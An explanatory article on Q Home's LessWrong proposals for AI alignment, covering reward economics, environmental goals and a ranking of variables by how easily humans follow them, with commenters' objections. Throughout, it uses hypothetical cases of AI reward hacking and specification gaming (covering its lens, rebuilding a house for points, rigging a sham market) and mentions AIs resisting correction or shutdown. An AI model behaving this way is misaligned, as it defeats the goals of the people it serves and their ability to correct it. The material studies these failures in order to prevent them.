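# Q Home's proposals for getting an AI to respect human values

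## Who Q Home is and what problem the proposals address

Q Home is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the informal discussion of AI alignment takes place. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Between 2022 and 2025, Q Home published three connected proposals on LessWrong for making an AI respect what humans care about without first giving it a full account of human values. The posts contain arguments, thought experiments and toy examples, but no experimental results or proofs.

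Q Home describes their work as philosophical and conceptual research and says they have no mathematical or programming skills, though they know a fair number of concepts from mathematics and computer science. So mentions of "mathematical properties" and headings like "Formalization" in the posts mostly mark work that somebody would still have to do.

Q Home has also written that some of their posts from before 2024 were worse, because they were very uncertain at the time about how events might develop. They do not say which posts. The earliest of the three proposals, *Can Reward Economics solve AI Alignment?*, is from that period. It was posted on 7 September 2022, less than three weeks after their first post on the forum. It suggests that an AI should treat human values and the objects around it as a system of meaningful trades, a "money system", and refuse any plan that would break that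 system.

Over the following ten months Q Home wrote mostly about reasoning, concepts and subjective experience, then published no new posts for a year and a half. In January 2025 they posted a request for reading material and for people to talk to about environmental goals (explained below). *Half-baked idea* (2025), posted on 4 February, proposed a method for getting an AI to care about real objects rather than images of them. The third proposal, *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025), followed on 30 April and ranked the variables that describe the world by how easily humans can understand and influence them. It also appeared on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, and drew 34 comments, compared with 15 for reward economics and 7 for the February post.

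Q Home made small edits to the April post that June and had published no newer post as of early February 2026. In December 2025, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* linked to the April post along with about 800 other items. The compilers had evidently noticed the post, but inclusion in such a long list isn't an endorsement.

### From literal goals to learned ones

In an old thought experiment, someone tells a very capable AI to make paperclips, and the AI takes the instruction literally. It compares plans only by how many paperclips they would produce. Cars, forests and people all contain usable matter, so a plan that spares them scores lower than one that doesn't. The AI would destroy them without malice, because the speaker left out thousands of conditions that a human listener would have assumed without thinking.

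Writing the conditions down does not look promising either. AI researchers usually state a goal as a reward function, a rule that scores the AI's behaviour. The problem of choosing one that captures human preferences is called outer alignment. LessWrong's reference page on *Outer Alignment* equates conveying the full intention behind a request with conveying the sum of all human values and ethics. If that is right, nobody can safely ask an AI for even paperclips until someone has solved ethics. Q Home's proposals rest instead on a bet that a small and fairly simple part of the intention is enough to keep a limited request from ending in disaster.

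The better-known response is to have the AI find out the missing conditions for itself. This is value learning: the AI infers what humans value from evidence such as behaviour or feedback, and nobody has to program the values in. LessWrong's page on *Value Learning* describes a version by the researcher Daniel Dewey. In place of one utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each way things could go), the agent starts with a pool of candidates and a probability for each. It then scores a possible course of events *h* by averaging over the pool:

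$$\text{value}(h)=\sum_{U} P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here *P(U | h)* is the probability that *U* is the right utility function, given all the agent's past interactions with its surroundings. For example, the agent might have two candidate functions. One, with a probability of 90%, depends only on the number of paperclips. The other, with a probability of 10%, rewards making a box of paperclips without hurting anyone. Melting down the town might score +100 on the first and −10,000 on the second, for a weighted average of −910. Making one box scores +1 on both, so the agent makes one box. This works only because someone included the second candidate and because both functions share a scale on which −10,000 is a large penalty.

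Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* illustrates the same idea with an example that a contributor to the *Value Learning* page retells. Someone writes a set of values on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope. They then give an AI the final goal of realising, as far as possible, whatever values the envelope contains. The goal never changes, but the AI has a strong reason to keep investigating what those values might be.

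Much of today's training belongs to the same family. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher in AI safety, lists three methods under value learning and specification. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal that would explain observed behaviour. Constitutional AI trains a model against a written list of principles. All three can be useful while capturing only part of what people want.

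### What makes value learning ambitious

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defined ambitious value learning in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for the AI to maximise. The function has to capture "what humans care about" well enough that an AI optimising it could make the world better than humans would have made it themselves. Imitation, by contrast, can at best match human performance.

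Shah treats it only as a way to define the behaviour we want from an AI, and sets aside how to compute that behaviour in practice. The definition can therefore assume unlimited computing power and data. It even allows the experimenter to place a human in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and watch what they do. These assumptions exclude several hazards that an AI could face in practice, such as acting on its learned function before the learning has settled, or meeting situations so new that the function no longer fits.

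Even granting all that, Shah expected to argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. The main obstacle is human error. A player who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and blundered, or may have wanted to let a child win, and the moves are consistent with both. To do better than humans, an AI has to know which of their actions were mistakes, which requires assumptions that someone has to supply. A commenter similarly argued that many goals fit the same actions, that brain data would itself need interpreting, and that each choice a designer makes to resolve this could specify the wrong thing. Shah largely agreed.

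In another exchange under the post, a commenter pointed out that a person given different life experiences ends up with different values, so the simulated environments would not reveal one consistent utility function. Shah answered that anyone who believes this has reason to give up on any framework in which an AI optimises expected utility, not only on ambitious value learning. The commenter was more hopeful and suggested that the AI first learn how people want their lives to go while they are still working out their values, and attempt the full utility function later. Shah thought this could work but noted that it hard-codes the assumption that people are not mistaken when they talk about how they want their lives to go.

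There is also no agreement on what the finished account should describe. The classic target is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then converge. In December 2025, RogerDearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* offered an alternative that would define human values through a scientific theory of where they come from. On this view, evolutionary psychology can explain both what humans value and why. Ideally, it would also indicate when they are likely to be wrong about what they value, for instance in circumstances far from those they evolved in. A commenter objected that human values are incoherent, and that copying them into an AI would not make it safe, since they include self-preservation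 and a drive for dominance. That objection applies to any plan to give an AI all human values, whichever theory defines them.

### Goals about the world

Several narrower problems arise even for an AI with a modest job, and Q Home's two 2025 posts deal mostly with these.

Goodharting means scoring well on a measure of a goal in ways that defeat the goal. For example, a cleaning robot whose score rises as its camera registers less dirt can raise its score faster by covering the lens than by cleaning the floor. The term is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control.

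One solution is to give the robot a goal about the floor itself. This is an environmental goal, meaning a goal about things in the world rather than the AI's sensor readings. Q Home's example is the difference between putting a real strawberry on a plate and creating a perfect illusion of one. An AI that relies only on its sensors can't tell the two apart.

Part of the difficulty has a known solution. A standard reinforcement learning agent acts to maximise the reward it predicts it will receive, which gives it an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. *Stable Pointers to Value II* contrasts this with an observation-utility agent, which judges future plans with its current utility function and does not try to predict what that function will output later. This agent gains nothing by rewiring its own scoring. But if its utility function evaluates only camera images, a good enough fake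 still gets the highest score, so the goal has to refer to what causes the images.

Referring to the cause raises the problem of ontology identification, which is finding the parts of an AI's world-model that correspond to what humans mean by their concepts. Suppose people want an AI to protect diamonds. Its best model of the world may contain atoms or quantum fields but no entry for "diamond", and the model may change again as the AI learns more physics. People kept using the word through several revolutions in the theory of matter because they could still point at the stones. An AI needs an equivalent way to find the same objects in each new model, or its goal will no longer refer to anything.

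In a reply to a commenter on *Half-baked idea*, Q Home wrote that they were addressing environmental goals, not "the problem of teaching AI morals". For example, teaching an AI to distinguish a strawberry from a picture of one doesn't teach it who should get to eat the strawberry.

### A smaller target

Another safeguard is to make the AI corrigible, meaning that it does not resist or manipulate human attempts to correct it, change it or shut it down. *Principles in AI alignment*, a page on the reference site Arbital, illustrates the idea with a suspend button that the AI has no reason to resist. Most goals do give an AI a reason to resist, because it can't pursue them once it is switched off. For this reason, the website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes "corrigibility is anti-natural" in its list of core problems. Q Home uses the word more broadly. Their examples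 of corrigible behaviour in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* include not killing everyone, not seeking power and not interfering with human brains.

The proposals are meant for a task-directed AGI, a general AI that carries out limited tasks set by people. Its opposite, which Q Home calls a "Sovereign", steers the world by its own grasp of human values and so would need something like the full account that Shah described. Q Home concedes in the comments that ambitious value learning is "a big 'if'" and says that a task-directed AGI can do without it. Such a system has to avoid affecting human values in large and unintended ways, but it need not learn them in any coherent form.

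TristanTrim, a commenter on the April post, did not think the smaller target was safe enough for an AI far beyond human ability. TristanTrim thought such an AI would be safe only if it was aligned with human values, and feared that an obedient "task genie" might kill people or grant stupid wishes that harm them. Q Home replied that people could instruct a corrigible system to protect humans from being killed, brainwashed or disempowered, and that the system would not do any of these things itself before receiving the instruction. This addresses the fear of killing better than the fear of stupid wishes. It still seems possible for a wish to harm people without killing or disempowering them, and Q Home's proposals are not meant to make the AI wise enough to refuse it.

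In all three proposals, Q Home looks for a structural feature that an AI could respect before it knows human values in any detail. In 2022, defending *Can Reward Economics solve AI Alignment?*, Q Home compared this to respecting someone's autonomy before finding out what they want. They argued that an AI could likewise keep certain properties of its reward system intact "before it gets to know human values". By April 2025, they were instead describing designers who draw a box around human values and instruct the AI not to disturb what is inside, though it may never learn which of the contents count as values. The difficulty is finding the edges of the box without a list of what it contains. In reward economics, Q Home looks for them in the system of trades that gives a reward its worth. In the two 2025 posts, they look to the limits of what people can follow and influence, arguing that nobody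 can care about something they have no way to consider.

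## Reward economics: asking an AI not to break the system that gives its reward value

Before writing the reward economics post, Q Home tried a smaller version of the idea in an informal LessWrong comment. In it, people tell an AI to make paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy. Unlike the AI in the original thought experiment, this one apparently can't use people as raw material, because without them there would be no economy and so no price. Q Home expected this version to go wrong too, but in a more interesting way, because the AI would have to take a whole system into account.

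Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked how the AI would decide what costs one cent. If it goes by the most recent sale, killing everyone would fix the price permanently, because nobody would be left to trade. The AI could then turn the Earth into paperclips without a glut lowering their price. In Gwern's comic ending, two survivors build a hollow paperclip big enough to live in, and one sells it to the other for exactly one cent in front of one of the AI's sensors. They then trade an ordinary paperclip for a tiny fraction of a cent, so that by the AI's accounting a one-cent paperclip is now one that humans can live in.

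Q Home added the condition that the market has to be active, and proposed a more general rule to deal with manipulation and monopoly: "100% controlling your own reward system is bad." Stating this rule to an AI is simpler than explaining why monopolies are bad, and the rule applies to far more tasks.

Gwern answered that an active market was also hard to define. If trading between computer programs counts, as it does on stock exchanges, the AI can hold the price wherever it likes by creating programs that sell the same assets back and forth.

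Q Home relied on the general rule. An AI that can reason about reward systems should realise that taking full control of its own system is a hack, and that rigging the economy is therefore something that "can't possibly be asked". Q Home distinguished such a hack from a solution that people merely didn't expect, which may be very good.

The distinction is useful, but it concerns what the AI can work out, and the designers would still have to make the AI care about it. Gwern's AI might know that nobody wanted a sham market and rig one anyway, because its goal involves only a price. The "100%" threshold is also easy to evade, since an AI could leave a small share of the market to humans. Q Home later suggested that the AI would have to learn what counts as absolute control in each system, and gave 90% as an example.

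Gwern also saw no conceptual difference between the proposal and ordinary paperclip maximisation, at least without much more work. Markets, evolution and the usual methods of training neural networks are so similar formally that the difference between them can be mostly notation. Q Home replied that these describe how an AI thinks, while reward economics is mainly about what it tries to achieve. An AI can look for markets in the world and study their properties without working like a market internally. That seems right, though it doesn't help with the sham market.

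### The money system

The September 2022 post replaces prices with a broader notion of value. The request to the AI becomes "make paperclips that have the value of paperclips for humans". Someone who kills everybody to get dollars gains nothing, because dollars have value only while there are people to accept them. Q Home thinks the value of most things, like that of dollars, exists partly outside people's minds, and that an action can destroy this value while leaving the thing itself intact.

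In the comments, Q Home related the idea to existing ones by dividing the effects of an AI's actions into three domains. The first is whether an action accomplishes the goal, which utility functions cover. The second is whether it violates human values, which models of human feedback are meant to capture. The third is whether it breaks a system or only changes it, which impact measures address by penalising an AI for changing too much. Q Home thought the third domain had received too little attention and wanted to combine it with the second.

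The method has roughly four steps:

1. Model the AI's rewards and the objects around it as a money system, meaning a set of meaningful trades.
2. Specify properties that this system must have, along with some obviously incorrect systems.
3. For each plan, work out what kind of money system it would imply.
4. Discard any plan that breaks the required properties, however much reward it brings.

The AI only has to notice when a price would wreck the system, as it would if paperclips were worth more than everything else on Earth. It does not need an exact price for everything. Q Home uses "obviously incorrect" to mean incorrect for almost any task or economy.

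The post has no formal model, but the check resembles a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(\pi)\in G$$

Here *π* is a plan, *R(π)* is its reward, *S(π)* is the money system it implies and *G* is the set of acceptable systems. Much depends on *G*, because a set that is too large allows disasters and one that is too small prevents the AI from doing anything useful.

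One of the post's thought experiments is a conversation with a townsman whose fundamental value is sweets. Q Home concludes that an AI with this value would seek worlds where sweets have the value of sweets. It would avoid worlds where that value has become inappropriate, and actions that sacrifice more than sweets are worth. The post summarizes this as "Get the reward. Don't milk/corrupt the reward. Act even without reward." The same reasoning applies to friends. If you want to save your friends, you shouldn't do it by turning them into mindless zombies or by means of eternal torture. If they have already become zombies, you have lost the reward, but you still shouldn't harm them for no reason.

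Q Home applied the check to several examples of specification gaming, which is close to Goodharting: an AI satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Suppose an AI earns a point for each house it finishes, so it builds a house, demolishes it and builds it again. After ten rounds it has earned ten points for a single house. This plan implies a money system in which someone can keep building houses forever without the number of houses going up. For most tasks such a system is obviously wrong, so the AI should reject the plan.

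In another example, an AI asked to make coffee treats the task as more important than the person who asked for it. Q Home objects that the AI would be destroying the thing that gave it the goal. They allow for exceptions, such as an AI that must save humanity after every human has turned self-destructive, but making coffee isn't that kind of task.

A cleaning robot could put a bucket over its head so that it no longer sees any mess. The value of the room would then change whenever the robot put the bucket on or took it off, and two identical robots in the same room would disagree about its value if only one wore a bucket. Few money systems work like that. This may be the most promising of the cases, because the test needs no opinion about what makes a room clean. Still, a robot that looks under the sofa and finds dirt also changes its estimate of the room, and it is right to look, so the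 AI would need some way to distinguish discovering information from hiding it.

Q Home compares this reasoning to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which permits a rule of conduct only if everyone could follow it. If everyone stole, there would be no personal property and so nothing to steal. They also suggest that corrigibility might follow from the same principle, because an AI whose rewards must depend on an outside force would have a reason not to take over that force.

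### Telling a broken system from a working one

A commenter named Slider objected to the house case. People often demolish old buildings in city centers to put up newer ones on valuable land, so a check that treats demolition as a sign of a broken system would reject ordinary redevelopment. Slider argued more broadly that judging a system is harder than judging an act, because somebody has to search through many details for the one that makes the whole system pathological.

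Q Home answered that different tasks assume different systems. People could specify the type of task, or the AI could work it out and ask when it was unsure. Q Home added that turning a worse thing into a better one is generally a much better idea than breaking something and repairing it without improvement. This separates redevelopment from endlessly rebuilding one house, but the AI now has to know which building is better. A developer and the tenants of the old building may disagree about that, and reward economics was supposed to let the AI postpone such questions.

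Slider also pointed out that bars of gold are no use to someone stranded on a desert island, and that a participant who can do every job better than everyone else has no need of a market. If an agent behaves well only because it needs goods from others, it can stop once it no longer needs them. Q Home replied that "money systems" is only a metaphor, and that their post had used almost the same example, of a person sealed in a basement with a lot of money. That reply addresses the point about gold but not the one about the self-sufficient agent. Q Home could give a better answer, which is that the proposed AI would respect the system because its designers built it to, whether or not it got anything in exchange. That would leave open how the designers could build this in.

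Slider eventually called the post "a constellation of musings which seem somewhat promising" and admitted being unable to restate the idea. Another commenter had similar trouble and asked for a summary, which Q Home gave in terms of information. An AI that hacks its reward changes the flow of information inside its reward system, and one that deceives people changes the flow between itself and them. Designers might specify acceptable kinds of flow without having to describe human values.

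### What the AI would have to know already

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked why the AI wouldn't have to understand human values, when the "proper value" of a thing seemed to mean its value to humans. Q Home answered with an analogy about two travellers who arrive in a foreign country and look up its laws. One obeys them because she respects laws in general. The other wants to kill people, so she obeys the laws while she gathers power, then breaks them all. The first traveller's goals depend on what she learns, and Q Home wants an AI like her. Demski replied that any supporter of value learning would already agree with that. Q Home said the proposal was in a way more radical, because the AI would start with the properties of simple systems and only later translate them into knowledge about human values.

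Demski also thought that a money system looked much like a utility function, since pricing everything is close to giving everything a quantifiable utility. Valuing paperclips only while people are around to use them can be written as a utility that depends on context. This seems mathematically correct, because a utility function can include the constraint in the formula above by giving every forbidden plan an extremely low score. Q Home later conceded that their claims might be expressible in utility theory, but maintained that they would lose useful features in translation, much as moral intuitions might if rewritten as precise goals.

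Demski's central complaint was that Q Home had not defined their terms. He split the discussion into three questions: how to get X, what X is good for and "What is X, even?" Q Home had spent most of their effort on the second, though the benefits were already enormous. An AI that valued sweets in the intended way would apparently preserve everything else that humans care about. It would not, for example, reduce people to dire poverty to secure the daily supply of sweets. Demski compared this to hearing that somebody knows a quick way to make a billion dollars. The listener doesn't need to hear why the money would be nice. He later doubted the analogy, partly because X was still so vague that it was hard to tell which question he was asking.

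Q Home replied that the idea was specific enough without a definition and tried to show this with what they called X statements. These are claims about tasks and systems that hold outside human ethics but that people can easily "charge" with human values. Suppose someone asks why an AI shouldn't turn the person who ordered the paperclips into paperclips. A moral answer might appeal to the value of life or consent, and then somebody has to define life and consent. The X statements on Q Home's list include these:

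- killing the person gives them less than they asked for
- destroying the cause of your task often makes the task meaningless
- in many economies, lifeless objects can't be worth more than lives
- it is often best to avoid states from which there is no return

Q Home thinks that X statements are more specific than moral claims but just as broad, and that there are many more of them, perhaps ten for each moral claim (the number is arbitrary). They should therefore give an AI more to work with. An AI could probably learn from games that some moves are irreversible, but it's much less clear that it could learn the relative worth of objects and lives without being told something about lives. It would also have to recognise the exceptions implied by words like "often" and "many", and an understanding of human values would help it do so.

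Demski suspected that Q Home was trying to get an "ought" from an "is" by having the AI learn facts about a system and derive from them how it should act. He saw two ways this could fail. A perfectly accurate description would contain only true regularities, such as the laws of physics. The AI can't break those, so they don't rule out any action. A less careful learner might include the AI's own behaviour among the regularities. If it acted foolishly early on, it could conclude that this is how it acts and continue, which would keep confirming the mistake. Q Home asked for an example, and wondered whether Demski meant an AI that destroys some paintings during a task and learns that paintings may be destroyed for no reason. They noted that the proposal allows human feedback.

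Q Home's own example of learning uses feedback. An AI in a video game must collect 100 points in a room with five coins, each of which reappears some time after the AI takes it. The AI finds a glitch that makes one coin reappear very fast, and is punished for using it. It guesses that its mistake was getting all its reward from one coin. When it later finds a way to change what coins are worth, it doesn't make one coin worth 100 points, because that would probably be the same mistake.

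Demski saw this as straightforward value learning, in which the AI has several hypotheses about what is good and feedback steers it away from some of them. Q Home objected that the hypotheses must be of the right kind. A rule against anything "glitch-like" would work less well as the AI grew smarter and its notion of a glitch changed, and it wouldn't translate into human ethics. But the example doesn't explain why the AI would settle on the better rule. One punishment is equally consistent with "don't take all your reward from one coin", "don't use glitches" and "don't collect coins quickly". Q Home eventually agreed that X statements need human feedback and that they narrow the gap between "is" and "ought" without closing it.

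### Norms and the state of the world

Other researchers had also looked for something easier to learn than values. Rohin Shah had considered AI systems that learn to follow human norms. Norms mostly rule things out and leave many acceptable actions, so an AI can respect them without knowing which outcome is best. Shah regarded written norms as only a starting point, because they have many edge cases if read literally. The AI would have to infer the rest from what people do and say, and handle norms that vary by time and place.

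Demski's own work on learning normativity treats norms as the result of complicated negotiations between people, so norms need not maximise any set of values. An AI can learn much about norms from how people behave, but imitation alone isn't enough. People can also tell the AI that something was good or bad. Q Home saw a parallel with reward economics. As they understood it, Demski would reuse a method for learning language to learn human values, while Q Home would reuse what an AI had learned from simple systems.

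Demski thought that starting with simple games missed what matters most about norms, which is that they arise between capable agents. An agent doesn't need norms if it treats its surroundings as lifeless, and a system that contains other agents is no longer simple. If so, studying a room full of coins may be of little use for understanding how to respect people. Q Home wrote that they had not understood this point, which remains one of the most serious objections to the approach.

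Trying to make the proposal more concrete, Demski guessed that the AI might infer the value of things from how it finds them. If most gold sits in vaults, its value probably has something to do with being there. He remembered earlier work that inferred human preferences from the built environment, on the assumption that people are fairly good at arranging the world to suit themselves, but he couldn't find the reference. His description fits a 2019 conference paper by Shah and others. In their approach, an unbroken vase in a room that people regularly cross is evidence that they have taken care not to break it.

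Q Home considered this a different approach, because reward economics need not start with human values or assume that anyone has optimised anything. Demski answered that the other approach could also work without a concept of "human", as long as the AI assumed somebody had shaped its surroundings. The obvious danger of that other approach is that the AI may assume too much of the present world is good, including suffering and death. Demski thought reward economics had the same weakness, since Q Home gave many reasons why the AI would leave things alone but few why it would improve them. He was willing to set this aside for now, because an AI that doesn't kill everyone would be a very large success. The weakness also matters less for a task-directed AGI, which people could ask for improvements, provided the check didn't reject a cure for a disease as a break with the existing system.

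### Cars, poodles and wider concepts

Q Home admitted to having only ideas, and no clear answer, about how an AI would learn the properties of systems and transfer them from one system to another. *Can you force a neural network to keep generalizing?*, which Q Home posted on 12 September 2022, five days after the post on reward economics, describes a related problem in image recognition. In its hypothetical example, a network has to tell cars from poodles. The network learns to use wheels, which cars have and poodles don't, but this distinction fails when somebody shows it a poodle on wheels.

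Q Home suggests that the network should first broaden "wheel" into a concept that fits both classes, such as "anything like a circle", since cars have round wheels and poodles have round tufts of fur. The network then learns that a car's circles are separate while a poodle's run together. A poodle on wheels should now confuse it less, or at least leave it with concepts it can still use. It can repeat the procedure on the idea of being connected, to prepare for a strange car whose wheels touch. Q Home also proposes using the network to alter the pictures to make cars look more like dogs and dogs more like cars, then training it on both the original and altered sets.

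A commenter objected that networks learn features more or less smoothly and in parallel, not one at a time. Their larger complaint was that the description left the mathematics too open, and that as far as they could turn it into mathematics, it seemed false. They thought the insight might be workable and recommended existing research on how networks cope with unfamiliar data. Q Home answered that they did not consider "vagueness" a meaningful concept, and that people should be able to discuss what learning is without the mathematics of neural networks. Q Home did not supply a more precise version.

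## Finding the real objects behind what an AI sees

By February 2025, Q Home had moved from trades and prices to environmental goals, and was asking how an AI that sees the world through a camera could come to care about the real objects in front of it. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* warns that otherwise, an AI that is supposed to provide a strawberry might put a picture of one in front of its own webcam.

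### A room full of animals

In *Half-baked idea*, an AI watches a room full of animals through a camera. Q Home assumes that the AI models the world as objects interacting in space and time, and admits not knowing how much depends on this assumption. The animals in the video have certain sizes and relative speeds. They also move continuously, so a cat doesn't vanish from one side of the picture and reappear on the other. These are simplicity properties, features that make something easy for humans to follow, and nobody has to define "cat" to list them.

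Q Home's first attempt is to have the AI look for the best world-model that contains objects with similar properties. With luck, it will find clouds of atoms that move much like the animals on the video. But it may settle on a model of the camera's screen, where patches of colour also have the right sizes and speeds. It will then care about the patches instead of the animals.

The solution Q Home proposes is to count. The world contains many objects with simplicity properties that never appear on this camera, such as the animals next door and the person who feeds them. A model of the screen leaves them all out, so it should lose to a model of the world. The full procedure has three steps:

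1. Give the AI a list of simplicity properties, taken from how things look and move.
2. Have it search, among world-models of limited complexity, for the one with the highest density of variables that have these properties. (A variable is anything that can change, such as a cat's position.)
3. Pick out the wanted objects in that model, which people should be able to read because they can follow its variables.

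Without a limit on complexity, the AI could pad any model with invisible cats. For much the same reason, Q Home also rules out useless variables and prefers density to a plain count. By density they tentatively mean the number of suitable variables that contribute to a particular relevant situation. If it meant the share of a model's variables that are suitable, the model of the screen might score higher than the model of the room, because nearly everything in a model of four moving patches is easy to follow, while a model of the room may also need air and dust. Q Home left both the measure of density and the limit on complexity for others to work out.

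Q Home argues that a physical object should behave roughly like its image because, by default, people care only about objects they can interact with meaningfully in daily life. If a cat didn't behave roughly like its image, nobody could use the image to find or feed it. Q Home adds that images are part of the world, so the world must contain at least as many suitable variables as the images do. That is true of the world, but a model of limited complexity may not have room for both the images and the objects behind them.

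A second example is a first-person video game in which the landscape and all objects are made of coloured balls the size of tennis balls. The player can push objects around, and a sun emits particles of light. As the player moves, their coordinates go into a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random, which makes arbitrary balls swap places. The player wants to push some boxes to a certain location. Q Home distinguishes five levels of reality: the picture on the screen, structures made of balls, individual balls, waves of light and individual light particles. The AI should settle on the structures, because a player can move a box by walking into it but has little control over a single ball, and light is too fast to handle.

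Q Home applies the same test to ordinary life by asking what people can change through normal activities such as walking or moving things. For example, they can change their distance from a bed, but they probably can't change the distance between two particular oxygen molecules without doing something weird.

A commenter thought the relevant range of speeds was huge, since people might sometimes want to travel close to the speed of light. Q Home replied that the properties describe actions people can perceive and follow, and serve only to pick out objects, not to set "moral speed limits" on what a person or an AI may do. A message may cross the internet at two thirds of the speed of light, but its sender doesn't move or react that fast. Q Home agreed that the speeds would have to be relative, because somebody lying still in bed is moving with the Earth.

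Two harder objections followed in the same thread. The first was that the method leaves too much work to the people who specify the properties, when the environment should do more of the selecting. The second was that an AI might assign the properties to atoms, quantum fields or individual cells, and that designers have limited ability to prevent this unless the AI communicates with people. The commenter gave the example of atoms that "want" to obey the laws of physics. Q Home answered that the method looks for objects and doesn't model anyone's desires or beliefs.

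That rules out the atoms with desires. But a skin cell can drift slowly and continuously without wanting anything, so it already has several of the listed properties. To exclude it, the designers would have to add a size condition and decide how small is too small, which is the sort of work the first objection was about.

### What people can follow and influence

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* generalizes the remark about daily life, proposing that by default humans care only about variables they could, in principle, easily comprehend or influence. Q Home argues that anything too hard to comprehend or influence in the past could not have become part of human values then. New values grow out of old ones, so when people start to care about something difficult, they do so because it resembles something easier. For example, people care about real strawberries because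 these resemble the sensory information about strawberries. A variable that is hard to comprehend or influence is therefore unlikely to matter to people now unless it is connected to a simpler one.

The words "in principle" allow for things people have never heard of. Q Home points out that cave people could easily influence the number of stone knives made of quantum waves, since all stone knives are made of them. They only had to understand how a knife normally behaves, not what it is ultimately made of.

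Q Home accepts that other kinds of minds might have values that don't fit the principle, but argues that the principle holds a priori for humans, however wrong they are about the world. This seems too strong, because the argument relies partly on how human values developed and partly on introspection, and people can be mistaken about both.

To turn the principle into a ranking, designers first choose the simplicity properties. Q Home gives the example of a green ball in someone's visual field, which is easier to follow if it moves continuously, smoothly and slowly, and doesn't have countless parts. Designers then check how well every variable fits these properties, including those nobody observes directly, and sort the variables into classes from V1 (the easiest) to Vn (the hardest). They rank actions in the same way. If changes in a simple action correlate with changes in a variable, that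 variable counts as easy to influence. Q Home calls this definition incomplete. Correlation is a weak test of influence, since opening an umbrella correlates with wet streets but doesn't make them wet.

For diamonds, the ranking puts the stones and their images first. Individual atoms rank lower because they are so small, and photons bouncing off the stones rank lower still because they are so fast. Quantum entanglements between a diamond's atoms and other atoms come last. A chair is easier than a fly, which is small and quick, or the Empire State Building, which nobody can push or examine closely all at once.

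Some pairs of objects are hard to rank. A train is bigger and faster than a dog, but it runs on a track and has no brain, so its movement is more predictable. Q Home concedes that combining several properties into a single ranking requires arbitrary choices and loses information. They think the loss is small because human comprehension and action don't seem to vary along many dimensions, though the evidence for this is again introspective.

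The AI uses the ranking to build a sequence of world-models. It looks first for a model made of V1 variables, then for a model made of V2 variables that predicts more, and so on. Variables in later classes have fewer constraints on their behavior, so models built from them can predict more. With diamonds, an early model might contain only bright shapes, a later one solid stones that stay put when nobody is looking, and a still later one atoms. Q Home believes that the classes follow one another without large gaps, so people could trace the diamond from model to model and even automate some of this. Anything beyond Vn is "noise". The AI has to predict noise because it can add up to a catastrophe, but people don't care about its internal workings.

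In February the AI had only one search to get right. The sequence also gives the AI a better reason to reject the screen, because a model that includes real cats can predict that a cat behind the sofa will come out again.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that designers might find diamonds in an unfamiliar world-model by describing what to look for. A carbon atom in a diamond, for example, could be described as a thing with six parts of each of three kinds, bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. Q Home doubted that anyone could create a language for such descriptions that covered every possible universe. Under the principle, the language would only have to describe what humans can follow.

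### Two life counters

Q Home compares the search for the right variables to using a memory scanner to cheat in a video game. The scanner lists the values the game has stored in the computer's memory. A player who wants infinite lives has to find the value that records how many are left. They lose a life twice, each time discarding every value that didn't fall. Then they gain a life and discard every value that didn't rise. Finally, they play on without losing or gaining a life and discard every value that changed.

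| Value in memory | Start | Lose a life | Lose another | Gain a life | No change in lives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 400 | 400 | 650 | 700 | 900 | out at the first loss |
| Random number | 81 | 17 | 64 | 5 | 39 | out at the second loss |
| Seconds left | 300 | 271 | 240 | 214 | 190 | out at the gain |
| Enemies nearby | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | out at the last step |
| Actual lives | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | remains |
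| Lives displayed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | remains |

Two values remain, which Q Home notes often happens in practice. One controls the actual number of lives and the other controls the number on the screen. This is the same problem as the strawberry and its picture, but the post doesn't discuss it further. More filtering of this kind won't help as long as the two numbers always change together.

The player could tell the two values apart with an experiment. If the player writes 9 into the first value, the screen soon shows nine lives and the character can use them all. Writing 9 into the second changes the picture until the game next updates it, but the character still has only two lives. An AI in the room of animals could run a similar experiment by covering the lens. The images would disappear, but the cat would still reach its bowl and eat. Without an experiment, the AI would have to wait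 for an accident, such as a frozen display that still shows two lives when the game ends.

An AI looking for the cause of an image must also decide how far back to go. Light, the strawberry and the farmer who grew it all help cause the image of a strawberry. The ranking rules out light because it moves too fast to follow. But a farmer is about as easy to follow as a strawberry, so the AI needs another condition, perhaps that the cause must look and move like the image.

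Q Home proposed a condition of this kind in a discussion with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a commenter who thought that the idea Q Home was looking for already existed as the Kolmogorov structure function. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The structure function separates the object's pattern from its remaining detail. It treats the object as a string *s* of zeros and ones, and looks for a small set of strings that contains *s* and has a short description:

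$$h_s(\alpha)=\min_{A\ni s,\;K(A)\le\alpha}\log_2|A|$$

Here *K(A)* is the length of the shortest program that lists the set *A*, and *α* is the maximum length allowed for that program. The result is the number of further bits needed to pick *s* out of the set. For example, *s* might be a string of 1,000 binary digits in which every second digit is 1 and the rest look random. A short program can list all 2<sup>500</sup> strings that fit this pattern, so another 500 bits are enough to identify the right one. A larger *α* may allow a smaller set and fewer extra bits, much as Q Home's later models predict more than the earlier ones.

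Q Home thought this might supply a measure of complexity, but they also needed a way to find the same object in two different models. Gietelink Oldenziel believed the framework could help there too, since two programs can list different sets that both contain *s*. Q Home replied that, for a long video about dogs, one of the programs might be a model of physics in which the dogs are stable clouds of atoms, and the structure function does not help find those clouds.

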